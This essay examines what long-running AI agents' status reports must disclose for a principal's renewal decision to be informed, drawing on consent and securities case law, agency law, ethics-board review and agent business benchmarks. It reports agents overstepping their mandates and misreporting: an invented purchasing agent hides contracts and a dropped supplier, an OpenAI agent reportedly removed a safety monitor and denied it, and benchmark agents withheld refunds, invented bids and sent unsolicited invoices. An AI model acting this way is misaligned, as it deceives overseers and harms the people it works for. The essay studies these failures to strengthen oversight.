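# What the status reports of long-running AI agents must disclose for renewal to be informed

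## Long-running agents, renewal and the status report

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by sending an email, placing an order, changing a file or opening an account. A long-running agent works toward one goal for days, weeks or months, mostly without anyone watching. Whoever set it to work has to decide from time to time whether it should continue, and they usually rely on a status report written by the agent itself.

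Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's servers, describes an agent that exists all the time but computes only in bursts, which makes "running" a slightly misleading word. The agent sleeps until an incoming email, a scheduled alarm or a message from another program wakes it. It then loads its saved data, does some work and goes back to sleep. The guide's worked example, which is a design rather than a record of a real run, is a project manager that lasts as long as the project does. It checks for overdue tasks every morning at nine and hands jobs to sub-agents, which keep their own records. If a design review takes a day, the agent sleeps until the answer arrives and then resumes work.

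The *principal* is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that decides whether it continues. The *mandate* is the goal, powers, limits and budget that the principal gives the agent for a fixed period. *Renewal* is the principal's decision to extend the mandate for another period, with or without changes. Before that decision, the agent delivers a *status report*, its account of the past period and the next one. The *execution log* is a record of the agent's actions kept by the software that runs it, regardless of what the agent writes.

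The last two are kept apart because a principal who has only a status report cannot tell whether it is accurate. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) reserve the word "verifiable" for cases where people can check success, compliance and important side effects against evidence outside the model's own narrative. A status report is part of that narrative. Zhu and Cai also separate three things often grouped together as "persistence": an agent's memory, a task record it can resume, and its authority to act. One of these can outlast another. For example, an agent's passwords may still work after its mandate has expired.

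### The furniture maker's purchasing agent

In this invented case, a small furniture maker gives an agent a three-month mandate to buy materials, with a budget of $200,000. The agent must cut costs by 10% and ask before dropping any current supplier.

By the end of the third month the agent has spent $160,000 and cut costs by 11%. It has also signed a 12-month contract with a minimum purchase of $90,000, opened accounts on two online marketplaces, and taken out a $25,000 credit line. It has dropped a long-standing supplier without asking and stopped inspecting one grade of timber. An import licence is still pending. In its first status report, the agent tells the owner only that costs fell by 11% and that nothing was late.

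Both statements are true, and most owners would renew because of them without much thought. But this owner would be renewing without knowing about a contract that has at least nine months left to run and a minimum more than twice the $40,000 the agent left unspent. The owner also couldn't judge the 11%, because part of it may come from the skipped inspections. If so, the firm may later lose some of it to bad timber.

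### What each choice requires the principal to know

At the end of the period the owner can extend the mandate as it stands, amend it, or end it.

I doubt that many owners, after seeing the full list above, would still think extending is the choice that needs the least information, even though it seems to change nothing.

Renewing the mandate on unchanged terms makes sense only if the agent earned its results by methods the owner accepts and those methods will work again next quarter. Renewal also continues every habit the agent has picked up. If the owner renews without hearing about the timber, the inspections stay off, although nobody at the firm decided they should.

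Amending the agent's terms requires more detail, because the owner has to know which term to change. An owner who has never heard of the credit line has no particular reason to consider a limit on borrowing. An owner who learns about the dropped supplier may dislike it for different reasons. The objection might be to losing that firm, which a phone call could fix, or to the agent changing suppliers on its own, which calls for a tighter rule. To choose between these remedies, the owner also needs to know why the agent dropped the supplier.

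When the mandate ends, somebody must take over the contract, close or take over the marketplace accounts, deal with the credit line and follow up the licence. In Cloudflare's design, scheduled tasks sit in permanent storage and survive restarts, so an agent that looks idle may wake next month and carry on unless somebody cancels them. An owner who ends the mandate after reading the two-line report leaves nobody at the firm who knows about the contract.

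A renewal is *informed* when the principal knows and understands the material facts. A fact is material if it could change a reasonable principal's decision, alone or together with other facts.

### What the principal sees and what the agent still knows

Software developers are probably the best-placed principals, since they can inspect an agent's work line by line. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, asking how they decide what to permit agents such as Claude Code and Codex to do. About 70% of the survey respondents had worked in IT for six years or more, and about 61% had used AI assistants for over a year. Both groups understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, such as outputs, changed files, logs and reasoning traces. They were less clear about the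 agents' decisions, use of data and other activity behind the scenes. Some practitioners set limits in advance, some followed the work as it happened, and some reviewed the result afterwards. How closely they checked depended on trust, time pressure and the stakes.

The owner of a furniture firm has less information. Timber and invoices arrive, but from the loading bay the owner can't tell whether an inspection was cancelled or found nothing wrong.

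Closer supervision during the period would help, though perhaps less than hoped. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of those in which the agent overreached. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people who keep clicking "yes" may just be tired. The same caution seems right for renewals. Four consecutive renewals are weak evidence that the principal likes how the agent works if all four were based on two-line reports.

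Even the agent may not know everything that happened. When Cloudflare's project manager resumes after a long wait, its earlier reasoning is no longer in memory, and it must reconstruct the situation from the saved conversation, a summary it left for itself, or its plan. The sample code also includes a nightly clean-up that archives tasks completed more than 30 days ago and deletes the records of multi-step jobs that began more than a week ago and have since finished or failed. A purchasing agent built on the same pattern would write its three-month report with most of its completed tasks archived and its records of early failed jobs deleted.

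Chat systems have had a similar problem. A since-replaced version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) noted that ChatGPT cut long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts, and that users might not know which parts the model could still see. So an agent can leave something out of a report without intending to hide it. The practical remedy is to keep the execution log for at least the whole mandate and have the agent write its report from the log instead of from memory.

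### What developers ask agents to tell people

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI released a new version on 29 October 2026. The accompanying announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI has similarly said elsewhere that developers and users expect an agent to fill in details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

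One of the five values in the new version is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Two more specific rules that matter for status reports appear in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article that compares the new text with the August 2026 version.

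The first rule concerns human oversight. OpenAI requires its models to cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or stop them, and to obey an order to pause. It forbids them to hide or falsify relevant information, directly or indirectly. This rule is at the level OpenAI calls Root, so no developer or user can override it.

The other rule, "Control and communicate side effects", covers changes that an agent causes beyond its goal. The model needs explicit and specific permission before it burdens the user far more than the request implies, or harms others more than social norms allow. Where necessary, it should also show the user the trade-offs between cost, speed and quality. This too was a Root rule until October, when OpenAI moved it to the User level, where a user can override it by saying so.

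It is debatable how much the move matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets it but passes on an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that little changes in practice, given what users could already permit. The move may matter more than that, because under the 2025 version developers as well as users could override a User-level default, and OpenAI acknowledged that users might never see the developer's instructions. Mowshowitz finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. If that holds for this detail too, a software firm that sells purchasing agents could tell them to report savings and delays but omit side effects, and the furniture maker would not know. The Root ban on hiding relevant information should prevent the worst omissions. But OpenAI wrote that ban into a rule about people with authority to oversee the model, and it is unclear whether a small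 customer reading a quarterly report counts as one of them.

Models also fall short of the rules published for them. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week before the new version came out, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A principal who relied only on that agent's account would have believed the monitor was still in place.

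Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses the text in training. Anthropic uses "principals" more broadly than the definition above, to cover itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. If a furniture maker rents a purchasing agent from a software firm, the furniture maker would be an end user, and the firm and Anthropic would be the other two principals. Anthropic wants Claude to speak frankly to users and to treat them as adults who can decide what is good for them. That is a sound disposition for the author of a status report, but it does not settle how often an agent should report or under which headings.

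The OpenAI rules in 日本時事新聞's comparison have the same gap. None of them sets an interval for reports, lists their contents, or requires an agent to say when it has nothing to declare under a heading. The side-effects rule applies mainly when the agent acts. Had the purchasing agent followed it, the agent would probably have asked the owner before signing a 12-month contract or borrowing in the firm's name, and it might have raised the timber inspections as a trade-off between cost and quality. With the import licence, however, the agent did nothing wrong and caused no side effect. It is waiting for an answer that the owner may need before planning the next three months, and only the general call for honesty about uncertainty comes close to covering that.

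## When a fact must be reported

The purchasing agent's two-line report left out six facts that the owner would have wanted to know. It presumably also left out thousands that the owner didn't need, such as every price the agent compared. Status reports need a rule for telling the two kinds apart, and the developers' published rules don't include one. But judges have had to write such rules for doctors, company managers and people who act on someone else's behalf. They have disagreed about whose opinion of a fact's importance should count, and about how important a fact has to be before it must be disclosed.

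### What a patient would want to know

By the early 1970s, most American courts that had considered the matter judged a doctor's silence by the customs of the profession. A doctor who failed to warn a patient about a risk could be liable only if doctors in the area usually gave that warning. The classic break with this approach is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

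Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI clerk with severe back pain. In 1959 William Spence, a neurosurgeon, operated on his spine without telling him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Nine years later he still needed crutches. Spence testified that mentioning the risk would have been bad medical practice because it might scare patients away from surgery they needed.

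The D.C. Circuit doubted that doctors had a custom about such warnings. If most doctors had never thought about it, a court could mistake their silence for a considered policy, and those who testified to the custom might only be giving their own opinions. The court's deeper objection was that a rule based on custom lets doctors decide what patients hear, although the choice of treatment belongs to the patient. It held instead that a risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position, as the doctor knows or should know it, would probably consider the risk significant. It left a jury to decide whether a 1% risk of paralysis met that test.

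The British counterpart is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which can lead to an unusually large baby, and she faced a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders would stick during birth. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not tell her. The shoulders stuck, and lack of oxygen severely injured the baby. The judges ruled that McLellan should have warned her. In their version of the test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. They took the words about the particular patient from *Rogers v Whitaker*, an Australian case in which a woman already blind in one eye faced a risk of losing sight in the other.

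Under a test based on custom, the purchasing agent could defend its two-line report by pointing to other agents' two-line reports. Long-running AI agents are too new to have much of a custom, and whatever habits they have come from their training and their vendors' instructions. The UK Supreme Court criticized the old rule for doctors on similar grounds. Courts applying that rule ended up approving differences in practice that had nothing to do with medical science and came only from how much respect each doctor thought patients deserved.

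An agent must also do more than answer every question honestly. Mrs Montgomery had told her doctor more than once that she was worried about giving birth to such a large baby. The Scottish courts held that these were general anxieties rather than specific questions, so the doctor had no duty to respond with the facts. The UK Supreme Court called this a reversal of logic, because the patients who know least about a risk are the least able to ask about it and most need to be told. Likewise, the furniture maker won't ask about a credit line they have never heard of.

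McLellan testified that she had kept quiet because most diabetic women would ask for a caesarean if they knew the risk, and she thought that was against their interests. The judges treated her testimony as further proof that the risk was material. An agent could use the same test on its draft reports. If it predicts that the owner would cap its borrowing on learning of the credit line, then the credit line is material by the agent's own judgment, however sensible the loan was.

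Both courts limited what doctors must tell patients. The D.C. Circuit thought it unrealistic to expect doctors to discuss every risk, however remote. It also excused them from mentioning dangers that people of average sophistication know about, such as infection, or that the patient has already discovered. Similarly, an agent can leave out the fact that timber prices go up and down. Both courts also let doctors withhold information that would seriously harm the patient's health, but this exception has no obvious use for an agent working in the furniture trade.

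### The "total mix"

In one respect, an owner reading a status report is more like a shareholder than a patient. Owners and shareholders both have to approve or reject a proposal based on a written document whose author has a stake in the decision.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) was about a document of this kind. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five people on its ten-member board. The board then proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the statement omitted several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

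A lower court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, since managers who feared lawsuits would bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. It must be likely that a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information, even if it would not have changed the vote.

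The importance of a fact therefore depends on what else is in the report. TSC's shareholders already knew about the 34% stake and the five directors, so the Court declined to rule without a trial that the missing job titles were material. The Court added that a statement omitting the stake and the directors would have been misleading as a matter of law. If the purchasing agent had reported its 12-month contract and the $90,000 minimum, it could probably have left out the name of the person who countersigned. A two-line report contains so little that almost any of the six missing facts would alter the mix of information.

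The test for renewals, whether a fact *could* change the decision, seems open to the same objection as "might". An AI agent doesn't fear lawsuits, though its vendor may. But it can write a hundred pages as easily as one, and the owner still has to read them, so the danger of an avalanche of information is probably greater than it was with TSC's managers. The test should therefore cover only facts with a realistic prospect of changing the decision. Where real doubt remains, the Court's reasoning favours disclosure. The Court resolved doubts in favour of shareholders partly because managers control what goes into the statement, and the purchasing agent has just as much control over its report.

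American securities rules also cover accurate statements that mislead. The rule at issue in the TSC case bars companies from omitting a material fact that readers need to avoid being misled by what the document says. The joint statement cited an investment bank's favourable opinion of the deal, which mentioned a "substantial premium" for TSC's shareholders. The statement did not mention that the bank had valued the warrants to buy National shares, which were part of the payment, at about $3.50 each when they were trading at $5.25. The lower court calculated that the bank's figure cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%. The companies replied that the premium was 14% even at $3.50, based on share prices in early October, when they set the terms. The U.S. Supreme Court left the dispute for a trial.

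The agent's claim that costs fell by 11% has the same weakness, since part of the saving may come from the skipped inspections. Under a rule like this, an agent that reports the saving must also report the skipped inspections. But such a rule isn't enough on its own, because an agent could avoid disclosing the skipped inspections by leaving the saving out of its report.

### Events that may never happen

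The import licence is harder to judge, because the authorities may grant it tomorrow. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in September 1976. During 1977 and 1978 it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 it accepted an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued.

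Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree in principle on price and structure, because until then the talks may easily collapse. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It also rejected the idea that early news would only confuse investors, quoting another judge's remark that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". To decide whether an uncertain event is material, the Court weighed how likely the event was and how much it would matter to the company. A merger is about as large an event as a company can go through, so talks about one can be material even when the odds of a deal are fairly low.

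Suppose the agent sees a 5% chance of losing the licence, which would cost the firm $100,000 in idle workshops. It also sees a 60% chance that a marketplace will add a $500 fee. Losing the licence is much less likely, but its expected cost is $5,000, compared with $300 for the fee. An agent that reported only what it considered likely would mention the fee and omit the risk to the licence.

### The agent's duty to inform

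A material fact has to be disclosed only if someone has a duty to disclose it. The U.S. Supreme Court treated materiality and duty as separate questions in *Basic*, where the company was sued for allegedly making false statements rather than for staying silent. For people who act on behalf of others, the duty to speak comes from agency law.

Section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, covers an agent's duty to report facts to its principal. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the section and considers how it would apply to AI. An agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows or should know if it knows that the principal would wish to have them or if they are material to the agent's duties. Agents must also disclose their own breaches of duty. In a dispute, the agent must show that it disclosed enough.

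The duty is broader than the doctor's or the company's because a principal is entitled to hear anything they would wish to know, even with no decision pending. A patient's right to hear about a risk depends on having a treatment decision to make, and a shareholder's right depends on having a vote to cast. A purchasing agent under this duty would have told the owner about the dropped supplier in the week it happened, rather than in the quarterly report. It would have had to report the change in any case, whether or not it saved money, because dropping a firm without asking breached its mandate.

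Kolt, a law professor, points out that "knows" and "should know" are difficult to apply to software. Researchers have not settled how to find out what an AI system knows, or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. A partial solution for long-running agents is to treat the agent as knowing whatever is in its execution log. An agent that signed a contract in week two and later lost the conversation from its memory "should know" about the contract, because it could have looked it up. This approach does not cover facts that were never logged, such as a supplier's hint on the phone that prices will rise.

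### What a fact is worth

None of these tests puts a number on how much a fact is worth. Decision theorists, who study how to choose under uncertainty, calculate one by taking the expected result of choosing with the fact and subtracting the expected result of choosing without it. They call the difference the value of information.

Suppose renewing the agent's mandate is worth $40,000 to the owner if the uninspected grade of timber is sound. If the timber is defective, renewal loses the owner $160,000, mostly because the agent would keep buying it and the firm would have to replace the furniture made from it. The chance of a defect is 10%, and ending the mandate is worth $0.

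- Without knowing whether the timber is sound, the owner does best to renew, which is worth 90% of $40,000 minus 10% of $160,000, or $20,000 on average.
- With the fact in hand, the owner renews if the timber is sound and ends the mandate if it isn't. That is worth 90% of $40,000 plus 10% of $0, or $36,000.
- The fact is worth the difference, $16,000.

The figure is an average, calculated before anyone knows whether the timber is sound. If the timber is sound, the owner renews as before and knowing makes no difference. If it is defective, knowing saves the owner $160,000.

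The agent does not know whether the timber has defects, because it stopped the inspections. It can report only that nobody has checked. At a 10% chance of defects, that news alone should not change the owner's mind, because renewing is still worth $20,000 more than ending. But it lets the owner have the timber inspected before deciding. If a reliable inspection costs $1,000, the sentence "we stopped inspecting this grade" is worth $15,000 to the owner. An agent that considered only whether the sentence by itself would change the renewal decision would have valued it at nothing and cut it.

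Renewal breaks even when the chance of defects is 20%, and at 30% it loses $20,000 on average. At 30%, an owner who knew the odds and knew that nobody had inspected the timber would end the mandate without waiting for an inspection, while an owner with the two-line report would renew.

The formula is stricter than the total-mix test. Under the total-mix test, a fact can be material even if a shareholder who finds it important would still vote the same way. The formula gives a fact no value if it could not lead the owner to do anything differently. A fact's value therefore depends on which options the formula includes. The credit line may not be a reason to end the mandate, but it is a good reason to renew with a limit on borrowing, so it has value only if amendment is an option. Similarly, the sentence about the timber would have had no value if inspection had not been an option.

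The formula is probably more useful for explaining why a fact matters than for deciding what to report. In practice, the 10% chance of defects would be the agent's own estimate. If the agent instead estimated 0.1%, the fact would be worth $160, less than the cost of the inspection, and leaving it out would look justified. The owner could not challenge that estimate, because the calculation would not appear in the report.

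### Facts that matter only together

Suppose, leaving the timber aside, that renewal is worth $40,000 before counting two costs that the agent has not mentioned. A new supplier's introductory price will soon end, adding $25,000 to next quarter's bills. The agent's bulk orders will also need rented storage, which will cost another $25,000. The owner can avoid both costs by ending the mandate.

| What the owner learns | Worth of renewal on those facts | Best choice |
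|---|---|---|
| Neither cost | $40,000 | Renew |
| The price rise only | $15,000 | Renew |
| The storage only | $15,000 | Renew |
| Both costs | −$10,000 | End |

An agent that tests each cost separately finds that neither alone would change the owner's decision, so it can leave out both in good faith. The owner then renews and loses $10,000, and reporting only one of the costs would not have prevented this.

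Courts have considered undisclosed facts together as well as separately. The D.C. Circuit wrote its test to cover a "risk or cluster of risks", and in the TSC case the U.S. Supreme Court stated that its conclusion was the same whether it took the omissions separately or together. The total-mix test could still give the wrong result if someone applied it to one fact at a time. The mix consists of what the reader has received, so each hidden cost would be compared with a report that omits the other.

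Testing every combination of omitted facts isn't practical, since ten facts have 1,023 combinations. The agent can replace most of these tests by asking whether the owner would make the same decision after reading the whole record as after reading the report. If not, the agent has to add facts until the decisions match. The report can combine small costs into one line with a total, so that twenty charges of $2,500 that aren't listed individually appear as $50,000.

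The comparison can still miss facts that cancel out. Suppose the agent hides a definite cost of $50,000 and an expected saving of $50,000. The owner's decision would be the same either way, but it depends on a saving that may not happen and that the owner could not question. The agent should probably report large items individually, whatever their net effect.

### Guessing what the principal cares about

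The dollar figures also omit anything the owner cares about besides money. The owner's father may have started buying from the dropped supplier forty years ago, or the owner may hate debt enough to refuse a loan at any interest rate. Likewise, the UK Supreme Court observed that some patients care more about the length of their lives and others about the quality, and that a doctor cannot determine by medical means which choice is right for them.

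The D.C. Circuit accepted that patients would ideally hear about anything they personally would consider significant, but it didn't require this because doctors can't read minds and it seemed unfair to make them pay damages for guessing wrong. This is a weaker reason to excuse an AI agent from finding out what its owner would consider significant. The agent may have three months of the owner's messages to consult, it can ask a question at any hour, and a wrong guess usually just adds an unnecessary sentence to a report.

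The owner told the agent to ask before dropping a supplier. An owner who only wanted low prices would have had little reason to give that instruction, so the agent should at least suspect that the owner values some of these firms for other reasons. Even a weak suspicion can justify a sentence in the report. Suppose renewal is worth $40,000 and the agent sees a 10% chance that the owner would rather lose $60,000 than lose this supplier. If the owner does feel that way, renewal is worth minus $20,000, and the owner would prefer to end the mandate and go back to the old firm. A sentence mentioning the supplier is therefore worth $2,000 on average and takes perhaps ten seconds to read.

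Kolt discusses a proposal to train AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they ask more often. But an owner who has to answer twenty questions a day might as well do the purchasing. Asking is least burdensome before the mandate starts, when one conversation about debt, old suppliers and anything else the owner cares about could cover the next three months.

An agent that knows its owner well could learn which facts upset the owner and start to leave them out. Kolt notes that AI agents can already flatter people and strategically withhold information. This risk is a good reason to keep both parts of the *Montgomery* test. The owner's known preferences can add to what a reasonable principal would want to hear, but they should remove something only if the owner has explicitly asked not to hear about it, as patients may.

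### A fixed list of contents

Every test so far relies on the report writer's judgment, and the owner never sees what the writer judged unimportant. The alternative is to fix the report's headings in advance.

American ethics boards, known as institutional review boards, do roughly this. They approve research on human subjects and review it again while it is under way. The US health department's *Guidance on Continuing Review* (2010) is older than the current version of the rules, but the department says it still reflects its general thinking. Boards following it review a project at least once a year, and more often if the risks are high. They see individual changes and problems during the year, but they still reassess the whole project at each review. The board can then approve the research again, require changes or refuse, which are the same three choices the furniture maker has.

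Guidance specifies what the researchers' status report should contain. The 2007 guidance from OHRP, the health department office that oversees these boards, has since been replaced, but it listed the number of people enrolled, a summary of unexpected problems and harmful events, and any withdrawals. Relias Media's *Continuing review*, a trade article on federal guidelines, adds interim findings, changes to the research, information about risks and the current consent form. The form described in Mid Michigan College's *Policies & Procedures* prompts the head of the college's board to consider departures from the approved plan and whether the researcher has followed the rules.

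Most of these items have an equivalent in purchasing:

| In a research status report | In the purchasing agent's report |
|---|---|
| People enrolled | Orders placed and money spent |
| Unexpected problems and harmful events | Late, missing or faulty deliveries |
| Withdrawals | Suppliers that left or that the agent dropped |
| Changes to the research | New methods, such as buying timber without inspecting it |
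| Departures from the approved plan | Breaches of the mandate, such as dropping a supplier without asking |
| Information about risks | The pending import licence |
| Current consent form | The current text of the mandate |

These headings would have required the agent to mention the supplier, the inspections and the licence even if it thought them unimportant, without having to judge what the owner values or estimate the chance of a defect. But none of the headings clearly covers the 12-month contract, the credit line or the marketplace accounts. The research lists have no line for debts and contracts, perhaps because scientists running trials do not normally take these on in the ethics board's name. People who write such lists include the problems they expect, usually based on the last kind of agent they dealt with.

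Lists also lead to arguments about definitions. In the TSC case, companies that sought shareholders' votes had to complete a fixed schedule and obey the general rule about misleading omissions. One item on the schedule required them to report any change in control of the company. The parties disputed whether National's 34% stake and five directors amounted to control, and the courts could not settle the question without a trial. The dispute hardly mattered under the general rule because, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained, shareholders would obviously care about facts suggesting influence, whether or not anyone could prove control. In *Basic* the Court went further and warned that a rule that makes one fact always decisive will inevitably cover too much or too little.

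A list shows omissions better than any general test does, because the reader notices when a heading for harmful events has nothing under it. In many cases, OHRP allowed researchers to write that there had been no unexpected problems and that harmful events had occurred about as often and as severely as the study documents predicted. Such a statement takes one line, and somebody can later hold the researcher to it. *M2P2 Monday Morning Practice Pearls #17* (2023), a National Cancer Institute tip sheet for its researchers, tells them to explain when harmful events were more frequent than expected, naming the event and how its frequency changed. Both kinds of report depend on a prediction made at the start. The furniture maker would need to put one in the mandate, such as the share of timber that inspectors normally reject, before "no more defects than usual" could mean anything.

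A false entry is still possible. The rules quoted by HHS require institutions to have written procedures for deciding which projects need someone other than the researchers to confirm that nothing material has changed since the last review. For an AI agent, the execution log could provide this confirmation, at least for anything the software records.

HHS advises boards reviewing ongoing research to presume that a project still meets the conditions for approval, and to concentrate on new information. This is reasonable when the board closely examined a detailed plan before first approving the project, but it would be risky to copy for AI agents. An owner who has renewed an agent three times on two-line reports has no such review to rely on, and should ask for the agent's full current status rather than only the latest changes.

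The sensible arrangement is a fixed list of required disclosures with a general test for facts the list omits, which securities regulators used in 1976. For the furniture maker, the list would need headings for contracts, debts and accounts as well as the ones borrowed from research. The owner could write the headings and the reporting date into the mandate. Similarly, under the University of Maine's *IRB Continuing Review Instructions*, the board specifies at the initial approval how often projects that don't need a full continuing review must send a progress report. The last heading should cover anything else the owner would probably act on or would simply want to hear. If the agent reports the credit line there in the first quarter, the owner can add a separate heading for debts in the second.

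## What the agent now holds and what it has promised to others

A company's balance sheet lists what it owns and owes on a given day. The furniture maker needs a similar list from the purchasing agent, showing what the agent now holds, such as money, logins and a credit line, and what it has promised to others, such as buying $90,000 of materials over 12 months. The claim that costs fell by 11% covers neither, and it would still be true if the agent had signed ten such contracts.

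Some items belong on both lists. The credit line lets the agent spend $25,000 that the owner never budgeted, and the firm must repay whatever the agent draws.

### What a bank balance leaves out

People who test whether AI agents can run a business usually score them on money. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a startup that puts agents in charge of shops and cafés, simulates a year of running a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine's location and finds suppliers by email, some of whom try to cheat it. Unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. Over five runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,514.70 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with an average of $11,181.87.

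Under its instructions, only the agent's final bank balance counts, so withholding a refund it owes leaves it with a higher score. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, in a competitive version of the test, Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, invented supplier bids, and broke agreements with rival agents. An owner who saw only the balance would have mistaken money owed to customers for profit.

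Andon Labs has since repeated the exercise with real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and could create sub-agents. The 15 businesses together made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with a loss of $89 per business, though it sold nothing. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came last with a loss of $256 per business, and it promised customers things it did not yet have.

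Andon Labs lists the sales and the loss for each business, such as two sales and a $503 loss for one that sold funeral programmes. Anyone taking over that business would also need the website login and would want to know whether either customer could still ask for a refund, since the test's rules required easy refunds.

An agent's bank balance can leave out the cost of computing, which can exceed all its other costs combined. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each had $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Their combined bank balance fell by about $360, while their computing cost about $2,800. An owner who saw only the bank statements would have seen about a ninth of the total cost.

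One of the seven, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sold audits of software projects. When it hit the limit on its email account, it bought a subscription to another email service, which blocked it after 113 more messages. It then sent 50 invoices, for $12,350 in total, to strangers who had not ordered anything, and angered a number of them. A second agent sent another $81 in unsolicited invoices. Nobody had agreed to pay, so it would be a mistake to record the $12,431 as money that customers owe. The Qwen agent had acquired only an email subscription, and Bottleneck Labs voided every invoice.

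### Counting what the agent holds

Money is the easiest holding to count if the report separates what the agent has spent from what it has set aside for orders already placed. The other holdings are computing power, accounts, credentials and permissions, copies of data, sub-agents, and scheduled jobs that will run after the period ends.

Even an ordinary office agent can be connected to many systems. In the survey of typical business agents in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, by Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), an agent that handles invoices connects to banking, email, document storage, accounting software and the company's main business system. They argue that a company supplying agents in Europe should begin with an exhaustive inventory of each agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. The inventory is meant to help suppliers work out which laws apply,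 but an owner deciding what to switch off needs most of the same information.

Sub-agents can add to the list of accounts a report needs to cover. In Andon Labs' real businesses, a lead agent acts as chief executive while sub-agents handle purchasing, customers and logistics (Fortune, 2026). If each sub-agent has its own logins, a report covering only the lead agent's accounts could omit most of the accounts in use.

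For every kind of holding, the count should satisfy a simple equation:

opening balance + acquired − released = closing balance

For the furniture maker, with some invented detail, it might look like this:

| Holding | Opening | Acquired | Released | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspent budget | $200,000 | $0 | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| Credit the agent can draw | $0 | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Supplier and marketplace accounts | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
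| Sub-agents | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Scheduled jobs | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The zero under "Released" for accounts needs explaining, because the agent dropped a supplier but still has eight accounts instead of seven. Presumably nobody closed the old login, so the agent can still place orders with a firm it no longer buys from.

The equation catches mistakes only if the closing balance comes from a separate count. An agent that forgets a marketplace account will leave it out of both "Acquired" and "Closing", and the row will still add up. The closing figures should come from the bank, the marketplaces and the software that stores the agent's passwords, not from the agent's memory.

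A café in Stockholm shows how bad that memory can be. Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, $21,000 to run the place. Mona arranged the electricity, opened accounts with wholesalers and got permits for outdoor seating. But Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that none of the dishes used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. When an old order fell outside the window, Mona forgot placing it. If Mona had written the closing stock list from memory, it would probably have left out the gloves.

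The opening balance can also be wrong. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded on their behalf for a week, and one bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had. A purchasing agent that doesn't know what is in the firm's warehouse can likewise buy timber the firm already has.

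### Why a list of changes isn't enough

A report that lists only what changed is shorter, but it can leave an earlier omission uncorrected. Suppose the agent overlooks one marketplace account in its first report and lists only new accounts after that. If it opens no more, its next three reports are correct, and the owner can read a year of reports without learning that the account exists. A full list gives the agent another chance to find the account each quarter and gives the owner something to compare with the firm's invoices.

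An agent's holdings can change without the agent doing anything. A lender may raise the credit limit, a free trial may turn into a paid subscription, or a software update may let an old login see more data. An account the agent needed in March may no longer be useful by June, even if the account itself hasn't changed. Without a current list, a new office manager would need every past report to work out what the agent has now.

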